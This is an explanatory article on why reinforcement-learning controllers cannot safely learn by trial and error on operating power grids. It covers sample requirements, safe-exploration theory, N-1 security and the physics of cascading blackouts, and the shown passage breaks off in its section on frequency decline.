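# Why learning controllers cannot explore on operating power grids

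## What exploration means and how a power grid is run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something without being given a list of correct decisions. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Programs trained this way have learned to play Go and Atari video games, and since about 1999 power engineers have studied whether the same methods could help run electricity grids. Losing a game does no harm, but a bad switching decision on a grid can overload equipment or cut off customers. Many researchers therefore think that a learning controller cannot explore on an operating grid.

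### State, action, reward and policy

The program, called an agent in the literature, acts as the grid's controller and works in a loop. At each step it observes the state of its environment, which on a grid might include the power flowing on each line, the voltage at each substation and the position of the switches. The controller then picks an action, such as opening a line. The environment moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a single number that rates the outcome. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, one turn of this loop covers five minutes of grid time (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*).

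The controller aims at a long-run total and not at the next reward alone. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, it tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Many algorithms pursue this total by estimating a quantity Q(s, a), the total that the controller can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step the algorithm compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, and moves the old figure part of the way towards the new one. If all the estimates were right, the controller would only need to pick the action with the highest Q.

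Human designers write the reward, and they can include penalties for unsafe outcomes. Ernst, Glavic and Wehenkel (2003), in *Power Systems Stability Control*, trained a controller for a dynamic brake, a large resistor that briefly absorbs power to keep generators in step after a short circuit. The reward was mildly negative while the generators swung against one another or the brake was on, and −1000 when the generators fell out of step altogether. The controller learns that an action leads to such a penalty only by taking that action or a very similar one.

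### Two ways of exploring

A controller that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out whether an action it had neglected was better. In *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems*, Chen, Qu and colleagues describe this as the dilemma between exploration and exploitation. Algorithms deal with it in different ways.

The simplest method, called "epsilon-greedy", is for the controller to take a random action with probability ε and the action it currently rates best the rest of the time. Ernst and his co-authors set ε at 0.1 for the brake controller, which learned in a simulator, and at 0.01 for a second controller that represented one learning on a live grid. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so about three a day would be random at ε = 0.01 and about twenty-nine at ε = 0.1. Unless the designers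 remove the dangerous actions from the list beforehand, the random draw is as likely to pick any one of them as any harmless one.

Other algorithms build the randomness into the policy, which assigns a probability to every action, and the controller samples from those probabilities. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which researchers have often applied to grid problems, works this way. Suppose that in some state the policy assigns 70% to leaving the grid alone, 25% to rearranging a substation and 5% to opening a particular line. The controller will then open the line about once in twenty times that it is in that state. Training shifts probability towards actions that have earned good rewards, so the controller usually samples a narrower range of actions over time. Designers who worry that the range will narrow too early can add a term to the objective that rewards keeping the probabilities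 spread out.

Exploration, in the sense that matters for grids, means taking an action whose effect the controller cannot yet predict, in order to learn from the result. Controllers usually explore by choosing actions with some randomness, but exploration does not require it.

### Live system, simulator, stored records

A controller can learn from the live system, a simulator, or stored records. On the live system, its actions operate real equipment and affect customers, and exploration there is called online exploration. In a simulator, a model computes how the grid would have responded, and a failed trial ends with a restart. With stored records, the controller takes no actions during training and learns from logs of what operators or existing controllers did and what followed.

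An "on-policy" method has to run the policy it is improving, so it needs a live system or a simulator. An "off-policy" method can learn from decisions that another policy made. Chen and colleagues therefore prefer off-policy methods where no accurate simulator exists, since grid companies already hold large amounts of operating data from their existing controllers. They note that off-policy methods converge more slowly and need more data.

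The word "off-line" can mislead, because Ernst and his co-authors used it for learning in a simulator, while machine learning researchers now mostly use it for learning from stored records. *Reinforcement Learning for Electric Power System Decision and Control* (Glavic, Fonteneau and Ernst, 2017) calls learning from stored records "batch" reinforcement learning.

### How operators run a grid

An electricity grid has two layers. The transmission grid carries power over long distances at 100,000 to 765,000 volts, because high voltage reduces losses. Transformers then lower the voltage for the distribution grid, which supplies homes and most businesses. A system operator is the organisation that runs either layer and is responsible for its security.

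Supply has to match demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. The frequency of the alternating current falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Operators hold power in reserve to correct these deviations. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the European Union's rulebook for running transmission systems, distinguishes reserves that stop a deviation from growing, reserves that return the frequency to its normal value, and reserves that replace the ones already in use.

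Each line also has a limit on how much current it can carry, because current heats the metal, and an overheated line sags towards the ground or suffers damage. Operators may allow a short overload if they have prepared a way to end it within the permitted time. They cannot choose the route that power takes. Power divides among all the available paths according to physical law, and when a line is disconnected, its share moves at once onto the remaining lines.

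Protection relays protect equipment by disconnecting a line, transformer or generator when current, voltage or impedance passes a set limit. They act within fractions of a second, without a command from the control room. Higher levels of control are slower. Automatic generation control adjusts power stations over several seconds, and scheduling generation takes minutes to a day.

Control room operators watch the whole grid and intervene where the automatic devices are not enough. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, describe the operators' work as a cycle of four steps: noticing what is happening, working out what it means, projecting what various actions would do, and carrying one out. Because of the third step, an operator normally has a forecast of an action's effect, from a calculation or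 from long experience, before taking it.

The cheapest interventions are topology actions, which cost almost nothing. They open or close lines or busbar couplers to change the paths power takes. A busbar is the conductor inside a substation to which lines, generators and loads connect, and a coupler joins two busbars. Opening the coupler in effect splits the substation in two. European rules require operators to consider the risk that switching will itself cause a failure or a short circuit.

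In redispatch, operators order generators to change their output to relieve an overloaded line. This costs money because producers want compensation. To control voltage, operators adjust transformer taps, switch capacitors and reactors, and change the voltage settings of generators. The measure they most want to avoid is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers.

Much of the interest in learning controllers comes from the large number of possible topology actions. Viebahn and colleagues, some of whom work for the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, studied a corner of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with only seven controllable substations. Changing one substation gave about 200 possible arrangements, changing two gave about 15,000 and changing three about 600,000. Checking all 600,000 at one second each would take about a week. In a simulation of a day in the near future, a simple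 controller that picked the best single change at each moment reduced the overloads but did not remove them. Changing a single substation would not have been enough, and a reinforcement learning controller removed the overloads by rearranging two or three in sequence.

### N-1 security

System operators plan for failures before they happen. A grid has N-1 security when it survives the loss of any single element, such as a line or a generator, without a cascade or a large loss of supply. A cascade is a sequence of disconnections in which each one overloads or destabilises what remains. The European Commission's legal definition is stricter and requires that, after a contingency, the elements still in operation can cope with the new situation without violating any operational security limit. Each operator keeps a list of the contingencies it has to consider. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485*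 (2017), in the version that applies in Britain, defines an ordinary contingency as one affecting a single branch (a connection) or injection (a point where power enters or leaves). The lists also include some multiple failures with a common cause.

Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts, and each is carrying 60. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other has to carry 120, so the pair is not N-1 secure. In the European classification, this grid would be in the "alert" state if no available remedy could bring the flow back within limits in time. Once a limit is broken, the grid is in the "emergency" state. European operators must simulate the listed failures at least every 15 minutes to determine which state the grid is in.

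Operators do not have to meet the criterion during a switching sequence or while they prepare and carry out a remedy. They also do not have to meet it where the consequences would stay local, unless a member state decides otherwise.

A learning controller can take an action that keeps every measured flow and voltage within its limit but breaks N-1 security, because it removes the margin the grid would need for the next failure. A reward computed from measurements alone would not penalize that action. The lost margin shows up only in a calculation of what would happen after each possible failure, and a controller that learns purely by trial does not make that calculation.

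### The claim in exact terms

The claim is that a system operator cannot let a controller learn by trial and error on a transmission or distribution grid that is supplying customers. The controller would be taking topology, redispatch, voltage-control or load-shedding actions whose effects it cannot yet predict, in order to learn from the results. Here "cannot" means that such trials would be too risky, too costly or against the rules. They are technically possible, since a computer can send a switching command as easily as a human operator can.

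The claim covers working grids with real customers. It excludes simulators, laboratory networks, and equipment on the customer's side of the meter, such as a single building's heating, where a poor decision does little more than make a room cold.

Whether a controller can explore on an operating grid depends heavily on how much it doesn't know and on what other people know. Suppose engineers have calculated that twenty topology actions would each keep a grid N-1 secure, and they let a controller pick among them at random to learn which relieves congestion best. The controller is exploring, because it cannot predict the result, but the operator has good grounds to expect that the result will stay within limits. The claim that controllers cannot explore is far more plausible for actions that nobody has checked than for these twenty.

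Operators sometimes experiment on live grids to learn how they behave, and this is an established practice, at least when people plan the experiments. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* defines "operational tests", and one purpose of these tests is to acquire information on how a transmission system behaves under abnormal conditions.

Two other uses of a learned controller are easy to confuse with exploration. In the first, engineers train a policy elsewhere, freeze it and install it. The frozen policy can still make mistakes, including bad ones in situations its training did not cover, but it never acts in order to learn. In the second, engineers install a controller that keeps updating its policy from what it observes on the live grid. This controller need not explore, because it can always take the action it estimates to be best and correct its estimates when the outcome differs from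 the forecast. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from exploration, since each update may lead the controller to choose an action it has never taken before.

### On-line and off-line modes in early work

Ernst, Glavic and Wehenkel set out early on the choice between learning on the real power system and learning in a simulator, and they saw value in both. In their on-line mode, the controller interacts with the real system, needs no model of it and can follow changing conditions. They valued this mode for phenomena that are hard to simulate. Its main drawback, they wrote, was that the controller might jeopardise the system's stability because it starts with no experience. They proposed training it in a simulator first. Once it behaved well enough, engineers could either move it to the real system and let it keep learning, or install the finished policy without further learning.

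The researchers tested the on-line mode on a simulated grid with four generators. The controller adjusted a device that changes the effective impedance of a transmission line, to damp power swings they had provoked by altering the generators' voltage regulators. After ten minutes of learning, the swings were still very large and the controller's actions looked almost random. After an hour the swings had begun to die down, and after ten hours they were much smaller. ε was only 0.01 throughout. A low rate of deliberate randomness therefore gives little protection at the start, because even the action the controller rates best is then a guess.

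About thirteen years later, Glavic and colleagues reviewed the main journal publications on the subject and found that all of them had used a model of the grid for learning. They explained that designers of grid controls accept only techniques that they fully understand and that are sure to work, and that exploration would be dangerous if the controller acted directly on the system. They proposed a learning module that explores in a model supplemented with events from the real grid, and a separate execution module that applies the results without exploring. But they expected the prevailing approach to become one in which a controller learns first from a model and then improves on the real system, using methods that keep the probability of a harmful policy low.

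Later reviews report much the same practice. Chen and colleagues write, without citing a rule, that operators generally do not allow poorly trained policies on real grids for safety reasons. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers seldom train on real systems, and that those who do work mostly in low-risk settings such as energy management in buildings. These reviews are good evidence of what engineers do and fear, but weaker evidence that live exploration is impossible, because engineers have rarely tried it and so have few results to show how badly it would go.

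## Learning theory: what trial and error requires

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning, the step-by-step method of estimating Q(s, a), eventually arrives at the correct values. Their proof covers a finite list of states and actions, and assumes that the controller keeps trying every action in every state without limit and that the probabilities of the outcomes never change. On a grid, the controller would therefore need very many trials, a way to return to states it has left, and a network that responds in ten years as it does today. Modern algorithms need far fewer trials because they use neural networks to estimate the value of an unfamiliar state from similar ones, but they still need all three to some degree.

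### How long the trials would take

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so ten million training steps would take about 95 years on a live grid. Researchers report training grid controllers with both fewer and more steps than that. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for five simulated tasks, using between 1 million and 20 million steps for each. The controller trained for 20 million steps decides which of 54 generators to run, and at what output, on a standard test grid with 118 buses (connection points). It decides every half hour, or 17,520 times a year, so training that took under nine minutes in the simulator would take about 1,142 years on a real grid.

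*Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) covers a smaller problem, a local energy market on a 34-bus distribution grid. Each training run lasted 10,000 simulated days, or about 27 years, and the researchers ran nine versions. At the low end, van der Sar and colleagues trained their baseline topology controller for 100,000 interactions.

| Simulated task | Source | Training steps | Time per step | Time on one live grid |
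|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology control, 14 substations | van der Sar and colleagues | 100,000 | 5 minutes | 1 year, if every interval counted |
| Data-centre microgrid | Pan and colleagues | 1 million | 5 minutes | 9.5 years |
| Local energy market | *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* | 240,000 | 1 hour | 27 years |
| Flexible loads on a distribution grid | Pan and colleagues | 3 million | 30 minutes | 171 years |
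| Batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads | Pan and colleagues | 10 million | 30 minutes | 571 years |
| Generator scheduling on a transmission grid | Pan and colleagues | 20 million | 30 minutes | 1,142 years |

These figures probably overstate what the controllers need. Simulated steps take very little computation, so researchers have little reason to limit them, and most of these controllers started with no knowledge. More training also does not always help. When van der Sar and colleagues added a simulated opponent that disconnects lines, they extended training to 500,000 interactions and saw no improvement after the first 100,000.

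Simulators also run many copies of a grid at once. Pan and colleagues used 256 copies for the transmission task, so each copy covered only about four and a half years. An operator can't do this because it has only one transmission grid. A distribution company might have 128 feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation into a neighbourhood. Pan and colleagues used the same number of copies for the flexible-load task, so learning on all the feeders together would take about 16 months instead of 171 years. But the feeders would have to be alike, and the company would be experimenting on the customers of all 128.

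A controller that acts ten times a second, however, collects ten million samples in under twelve days. The impedance controller that Ernst and his co-authors simulated learned to damp power swings within ten hours. The shortage of samples is therefore a problem for slower decisions, such as topology and redispatch, but hardly for automatic devices that act within seconds.

### Why most samples are uninformative

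In most five-minute intervals, the best action is to leave the grid alone, so designers often write a rule that keeps the controller idle until a line approaches its limit. Van der Sar and colleagues found that this threshold averaged about 93% of the limit in the controllers they surveyed, and they used 95% in their own. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmark tasks developed with grid operators, also used 95%.

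In a simulator the idle rule speeds up learning, because the program can simulate a quiet night in moments. On a live grid the controller has to wait through the night in real time. If a line passes 95% in one interval out of a hundred, the controller gets 1,051 chances to act in a year, and 100,000 interactions take 95 years. A well-run grid may offer even fewer chances. On the simulated 14-substation grid, van der Sar and colleagues also tested a controller that calculated the effect of each available action before choosing one. Under this controller, lines were overloaded in 0.014% of time steps, which would be about 15 intervals a year.

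Lowering the threshold would produce more data. Van der Sar and colleagues note that some designers lower it during training, but that this also harms training because the controller then has to learn when to do nothing.

The number of possible actions makes the shortage worse. The largest task in *RL2Grid* has 73,357 topology actions. At 1,051 chances a year, trying each action once would take about 70 years, and one trial shows only what the action does in one state of the grid. Designers can shorten the list. The easiest tasks in *RL2Grid* have 50 actions, which Marchesini and colleagues picked by running simulations for 72 hours and ranking the actions by how long the grid survived. A short list like this would make live learning much more practical, but producing it required a simulated grid that could collapse as often as necessary.

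### Resets and recoverable states

When a simulated grid blacks out, the program ends the episode (one run from a starting state) and loads another. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) uses a grid with 1,004 episodes, 804 of them for training and data collection. A controller can black out the grid in every one of these episodes and start again immediately.

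Researchers also use resets to choose the situations a controller trains on. Van der Sar and colleagues describe one controller whose designers grouped the possible starting states and drew from them according to difficulty and how often the controller had already visited them. The designers of another gave priority to hard episodes because the controller could learn little from easy ones. Others cut long scenarios into single days, since a controller that fails early in a scenario never sees the rest of it. In one training scheme, overloaded lines never disconnected during the first stage, and the designers introduced realistic limits later. A system operator cannot do any of this with a real grid, where demand and weather determine the starting state and heat damages overloaded lines at every stage of training.

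Learning theory can do without resets if the environment is ergodic, meaning that the controller can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. A controller that explores an ergodic environment for long enough will recover from every mistake. Power grids fail this condition because the controller's own actions are not enough to restore the grid after a blackout. Operators can usually restore it, but they need crews, telephone calls and power stations that can start without outside supply. If a transformer has burned out, they also have to buy a new one.

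Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) based a rule for safe exploration on ergodicity. Their controller may explore only with policies that leave it able to return to its starting state, with at least a probability the designer chooses. They proved that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore proposed a faster method that leaves out some safe policies, and tested it on problems including exploring simulated Martian terrain.

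On a grid, the rule would permit many switching actions, because an operator who opens a healthy line can normally close it again. But a return to the starting state has to remain possible whatever happens in the meantime. In Grid2Op, a line that disconnects because of an overload stays out for ten time steps, or 50 minutes, while the other lines have to carry its power. To estimate the probability of a return, the controller also needs to know roughly how the grid responds, which is part of what it is trying to learn. The rule doesn't account for harm done before the return, so it could permit a controller to cut off a hospital for an hour and then reconnect it.

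### Changes in the grid during learning

A learning controller averages over past results, and the average is only useful if the same action in the same state still has the same probable effects. Designers can preserve this condition through some changes by including the date, the time of day and the planned maintenance in what the controller observes, so that a January evening counts as a different state from a July evening. The controller then needs more samples, because it has to learn about each combination separately. On a live grid, it gets data from one winter a year, and a particular line may be out for maintenance during a cold spell only once in a decade.

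New power stations, lines and large customers are harder to handle because they change how the grid itself responds. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that Dutch electricity consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40%. The shortest training run in *PowerZooJax* would take 9.5 years on a live grid. If a Dutch controller began such a run in 2024, much of its training data would come from a grid that no longer existed by the end of the run. Its designers could weight recent results more heavily, but they would then be discarding samples that took years to collect.

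Simulated data hide this problem. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses 3.36 million snapshots of a standard 118-bus test grid, which is 32 years of data at five-minute intervals. The lines and power stations of any real transmission grid would change over that time.

Even modest changes in grid conditions can make a trained controller perform worse. When Pan and colleagues cut line ratings to 85% of normal, one controller's overload rate rose from 36% to 49%. Marchesini and colleagues list adaptation to changing conditions as an open research problem for grid control.

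### Safe exploration from a known starting point

All these difficulties are worst for a controller that starts with no knowledge of the grid, but engineers already know a great deal about their grids. Researchers in safe exploration study how a controller can use such knowledge to avoid causing harm while it learns.

Many methods labeled "safe" only discourage violations of limits. A common approach penalizes each violation and raises the penalty whenever violations exceed the permitted amount. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these algorithms ensure safety only after they have finished learning. In *PowerZooJax*, a controller trained this way for 20 million steps still overloaded lines in 6% of the evaluations. Su and colleagues report that some safe-learning methods have trouble meeting constraints early in training, so they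 need to train in a simulator first.

Sui and colleagues took a different approach in 2015 with the SafeOpt algorithm, which begins with settings that engineers already know to be safe and gradually widens the set. Suppose that a generator's voltage setpoint is 1.00, where 1 is the nominal value, and that the voltage at a nearby substation is 1.02 against a limit of 1.05. Engineers know that raising the setpoint by some amount raises the substation voltage by at most 1.2 times that amount. The substation voltage is 0.03 below its limit, so every setpoint up to 1.025 is safe to try. The controller tries 1.025, and the substation voltage rises to 1.035, less than the worst case of 1.05. That leaves a margin of 0.015, so the controller can now go up to 1.0375, again without risk of breaking the limit.

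SafeOpt does this with noisy measurements. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every setting, including those that nobody has tried. It chooses one setting at a time, whereas a grid controller makes sequences of decisions in which each affects the next. Vignola and colleagues deal with sequences, and their algorithm works as follows:

1. Engineers supply an approximate model of the system and a number, B, that limits how wrong the model can be.
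2. They also make sure that at least one policy would be safe, with some margin, in every system that the model and B allow.
3. The algorithm runs a safe policy for one episode and updates a Gaussian process with the results.
4. It draws a number of candidate models that fit what it knows so far, and looks for the policy with the highest reward that meets the safety limit in all of them. The policy must also be expected to yield enough new information.
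5. It repeats the last two steps. As the data accumulate, the candidates become more alike and more policies qualify as safe.

Under their assumptions, Vignola and colleagues prove that with high probability every episode meets the safety limit and that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. They tested the algorithm in simulation and on robots. They contrast it with ActSafe, a 2025 method that may perform poorly at first because it explores before it pursues reward. On a grid, poor early performance could mean months of unnecessary redispatch.

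This is the best argument that online exploration is possible. Its force depends on how well the assumptions fit a grid.

### Where the assumptions hold and where they fail

The first assumption is prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues state that without structural assumptions about the system, nobody can certify any policy as safe. System operators have an advantage over most because they have detailed models of their networks and long experience of running them. But B has to be a true limit on the model's error. If engineers set it cautiously high, they may find no policy that is safe in every system it allows, and the algorithm cannot start. If they can justify a very low B, the model is already good and the controller has less to learn. Engineers cannot rely on doing nothing as a safe starting policy, since a controller that did nothing on van der Sar and colleagues' 14-substation grid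 failed to complete a single test episode.

The theory also assumes smoothness, meaning that a small change in the action or the state produces only a small change in the outcome. This is reasonable for small changes to voltage setpoints, generator output or battery charging, as long as no device reaches a limit at which it switches. It fails for topology actions. A busbar coupler is either open or closed, so the controller cannot test a smaller version of the action first. Two arrangements of a substation that differ in the position of one line may send power along very different paths. An engineer can calculate the difference beforehand, using for instance the share of a line's power that moves to each other line when it opens. But then the assurance that the action is safe comes from the calculation, and the trial only confirms it.

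Protection relays violate the smoothness assumption even when actions are continuous. A line at 99% of its relay's setting carries power, but a line just above the setting may soon carry none. Engineers who know the setting can enter it as a limit and keep the controller well below it. If they don't know it, or the relay is faulty, earlier trials below the setting give no warning, however many there are, so the safe set in the voltage example would grow step by step until the line tripped.

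Three other assumptions receive less attention:

- **Fresh starts.** Each episode begins from a state drawn from the same distribution. The theory does not escape the need for resets, although an operator might treat each day as an episode if the grid returned to similar conditions every night.
- **Independent noise.** The proof treats disturbances as independent random errors with a bell-shaped distribution. A storm that disconnects several lines in an hour is nothing like this.
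- **An average safety limit.** The guarantee concerns the expected total cost of an episode. If a cascade costs 1,000 units and the limit is 1 unit per day, a policy could cause a cascade once in a thousand days and still comply.

The last of these is a serious mismatch. Su and colleagues write that most power system constraints must hold at every instant. In *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications*, Bui, Das and colleagues (2024) define a stricter version of the problem, in which the cost of every step must stay below a limit. They call such constraints among the most challenging in the field.

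Large grids are also a problem for the proof itself. The algorithm has to draw enough candidate models for at least one to be close to the real system. Vignola and colleagues give the number required as

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d(½B² + φ)))

where δ is the accepted probability of failure, d is the number of variables that describe the state, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. Take B = 1, φ = 1 and δ = 5% as an illustration. With one variable, 12 candidates are enough. With 20 variables, one for each line of the 14-substation grid, the formula gives about 32 trillion. These are calculations and not trials on the grid, and Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. An operator who relies on far fewer, however, no longer has the proof.

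Methods for discrete problems, such as Moldovan and Abbeel's, do not need smoothness, which might make them better suited to switching, but a grid has too many states for them. Dividing the loading of each of 20 lines into ten levels gives 10²⁰ combinations, before counting generators or switch positions.

### What model-based methods save

Most of the controllers in the table above are model-free, meaning they learn which actions work without learning how the grid behaves. A model-based controller uses its experience to build or correct a model of the grid, then tries actions in that model. Bui and colleagues recommend this approach where interaction is costly or risky, and Marchesini and colleagues expect it to speed up learning on grids.

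If a model-based method needed a hundredth as many live samples, the flexible-load controller would need 1.7 years instead of 171, and the generator-scheduling controller 11 years instead of 1,142. The first is feasible, and the second is not obviously impractical. The reduction could be larger, because engineers can write down the equations for power flow, and the controller would only have to learn corrections to them, such as how customers' demand responds to voltage. Ordinary operation supplies data on many of these corrections without any exploration.

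Model-based methods save much less where the unknown behaviour appears only in rare or dangerous conditions. If a certain combination of outages occurs once in five years, even the most efficient learner has only two examples after ten years. It could get more by causing these outages deliberately, but the operator would then have to accept the danger that made the examples rare. Similarly, a controller gathers no data about an unknown relay setting while it stays well below it, and can find the setting only by disconnecting the line.

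## Grid physics: how one action can spread and why it cannot be undone

When a controller opens a line, the flow on neighbouring lines changes at once. Usually nothing more happens, but occasionally the change trips another line, that trip causes more, and part of the grid loses power within minutes.

### A trial that looks harmless

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 420 megawatts, together carry 810 megawatts from a group of power stations to a city. Each line carries 270 megawatts. A controller opens one of them to learn what happens, and the other two now carry 405 megawatts each, 96% of their rating. No limit is broken and no customer has lost power, so a reward that counts overloads and disconnections stays the same.

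Before the trial, the grid could have survived the loss of any one of the three lines. Now, if either remaining line fails, the other has to carry 810 megawatts, 193% of its rating, and it trips too. The controller's action removed this protection, known as N-1 security, but because neither line failed during the trial, the controller learned to treat the action as harmless.

Repeating the trial would not help much. Suppose each line fails twice a year on average, and the controller closes its line again after five minutes. The chance that one of the other two fails in that time is about 1 in 26,000, so the controller could run the trial thousands of times and get the same reassuring result.

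Loading is a poor measure of security, even though a reward that penalises heavy loading would reflect the rise from 64% to 96%. If the three lines had carried 780 megawatts in total, opening one would have loaded the other two to 93%. That is below the 95% threshold that many designers use to activate an idle controller, but if one of those two lines then failed, the last could still not carry the total alone. Designers can add a calculation of possible failures to the reward, but they could have run that calculation without opening the line.

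Measurements also looked safe before a blackout in the south-western United States on 8 September 2011, even though the grid was not secure. The line that tripped first had been at 78% of its normal rating, and an important group of transformers at 83%, according to FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012), a fact sheet from the federal energy regulator. Yet 44 minutes earlier, one utility's contingency calculation had shown that losing one of those transformers would overload another. The disturbance lasted 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power, according to a joint investigation by FERC and NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards (FERC/NERC, 2012).

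Allowing trials only in mild seasons, when demand is low, would not remove the risk of a blackout. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis in electric power transmission systems* (Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2008) notes that many blackouts happen in spring and autumn, when operators have many lines and power stations out for maintenance. Each outage looks acceptable by itself, but the combination does not.

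### Overload and line tripping

An overloaded line can disconnect quickly, through its relay, or slowly, by sagging until it touches something and short-circuits. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, one line took 20 minutes to sag and short-circuit while carrying 160 to 180% of its normal rating, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the blackout that followed.

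The relay can act much sooner. The most common type on transmission lines divides voltage by current to get the "apparent impedance", and opens the line when this drops below a set value. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the apparent impedance falls. A severe overload also lowers it. For a given mix of real and reactive power (explained below), apparent impedance is proportional to V²/P, where V is the voltage and P the power on the line. In the example, P on the last line triples. If the voltage also falls by 10%, the apparent impedance drops to 0.9²/3, or 27%, of its earlier value, and the relay may open the line as if there were a short circuit.

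This happened to the Sammis-Star line in Ohio, which had no short circuit but was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage. The relay element that opened it, called zone 3, is a backup for distant faults and normally waits one or two seconds before tripping. The same kind of element tripped thirteen other important lines in less than five minutes. All the relays worked according to their settings, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that without these trips the lines might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes, perhaps long enough for operators to disconnect some customers and stop the spread.

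Another danger is "hidden failures" in relays, which *Identifying Plausible Cascading Events in System Stability Assessment* (Otomega and Van Cutsem, 2007) describes as defects that have no effect until another switching event exposes them. The defect can be a broken part or a setting that no longer suits the grid. A controller that tries unfamiliar switching actions creates the events that expose these defects.

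Otomega and Van Cutsem searched for possible cascades on a simulated grid with 55 buses and 23 generators, starting from 155 initial disturbances. Of the 714 sequences they kept for close study, 571 ended in instability. The simulated grid was already so stressed that it could not survive the loss of certain single generators, so these figures are weak evidence of how often cascades occur. But they show that even a small grid can become unstable in many ways once its margin is gone.

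### Voltage collapse and overvoltage

Alternating-current equipment needs reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines but does no net work. Voltage falls when there is too little reactive power. Reactive power does not travel far on heavily loaded lines, so generators and capacitors near customers have to supply it.

The reactive power a line consumes rises with the square of its current. If each of the three lines consumes one unit at 270 megawatts, together they consume 3 units. After the trial, the remaining two consume 4.5 units, and a single remaining line would consume 9. The local generators supply the extra reactive power if they can, and the controller records no problem.

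Once the generators reach their limit, voltage starts to fall, and the fall can make itself worse. A capacitor's output drops with the square of the voltage, so a 10% fall in voltage removes 19% of its reactive power when the grid needs it most. Transformers with automatic tap changers adjust the ratio between their two sides to restore the voltage on the customers' side. Demand then recovers, so the transmission lines carry more current again. In one of Otomega and Van Cutsem's simulations, the grid lost a line and a relay wrongly opened a second. A generator then reached its limit and disconnected a minute later, after which two more generators reached their limits.

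Voltage collapse can take tens of minutes, which may leave operators time to respond. Some grids also have automatic devices that disconnect several hundred megawatts of demand when local voltage stays too low for several seconds. The utility serving the Cleveland-Akron area had none in 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand there before the Sammis-Star line tripped might have prevented that year's blackout. However, it classified the cascade as one of overloads and power swings, not voltage collapse.

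Voltage can also rise uncontrollably. Lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they consume, and generators normally absorb some of the surplus. If high voltage makes one of those generators disconnect, the surplus grows, voltage rises further and other generators disconnect too. This mechanism brought down the grids of Spain and Portugal in April 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the separation from France. Operators did not have time to connect the remaining reactors, which absorb reactive power, because they had to switch them by hand. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that investigators had also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

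Overvoltage is a particular problem for a controller whose reward covers only overloads, because it learns to reduce the flow on heavily loaded lines, and lower flows tend to raise voltage.

### Loss of synchronism

All the generators on an alternating-current grid have to turn in step. The power that a line carries between two places depends on how far the voltage wave at one end is ahead of the wave at the other:

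P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin δ

Here V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the reactance of the connection (its opposition to alternating current), and δ is the angle between the two waves. The formula ignores the line's resistance. Power transfer is largest at δ = 90° and falls as the angle widens further.

Suppose δ is 20° with all three lines in service. Opening one line raises the combined reactance by half, so sin δ must also rise by half to carry the same 810 megawatts, which increases the angle to about 31°. If another line fails, sin δ would have to be three times its original value, or 1.03, but no angle has a sine above 1. The last line therefore could not carry the power even if engineers had switched off its relay. The power stations' generators would receive more energy from their turbines than they could send out, and they would speed up until they fell out of step with the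 city's generators.

Engineers call a grid "transiently stable" if it settles within 3 seconds of a disturbance, and "dynamically stable" if it takes between 3 and 30 seconds. In an unstable grid, power swings grow until relays disconnect lines or generators. During the 2003 cascade, the flow between Ontario and Michigan reversed from 3,700 megawatts westward to 2,100 megawatts eastward in about a second.

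### Frequency decline

Relays that open lines during such swings may split the grid into islands, areas no longer connected to one another by alternating current. In the example, the island with the power stations suddenly has 810 megawatts too much generation, so its frequency rises, while the city has 810 megawatts too little, so its frequency falls.

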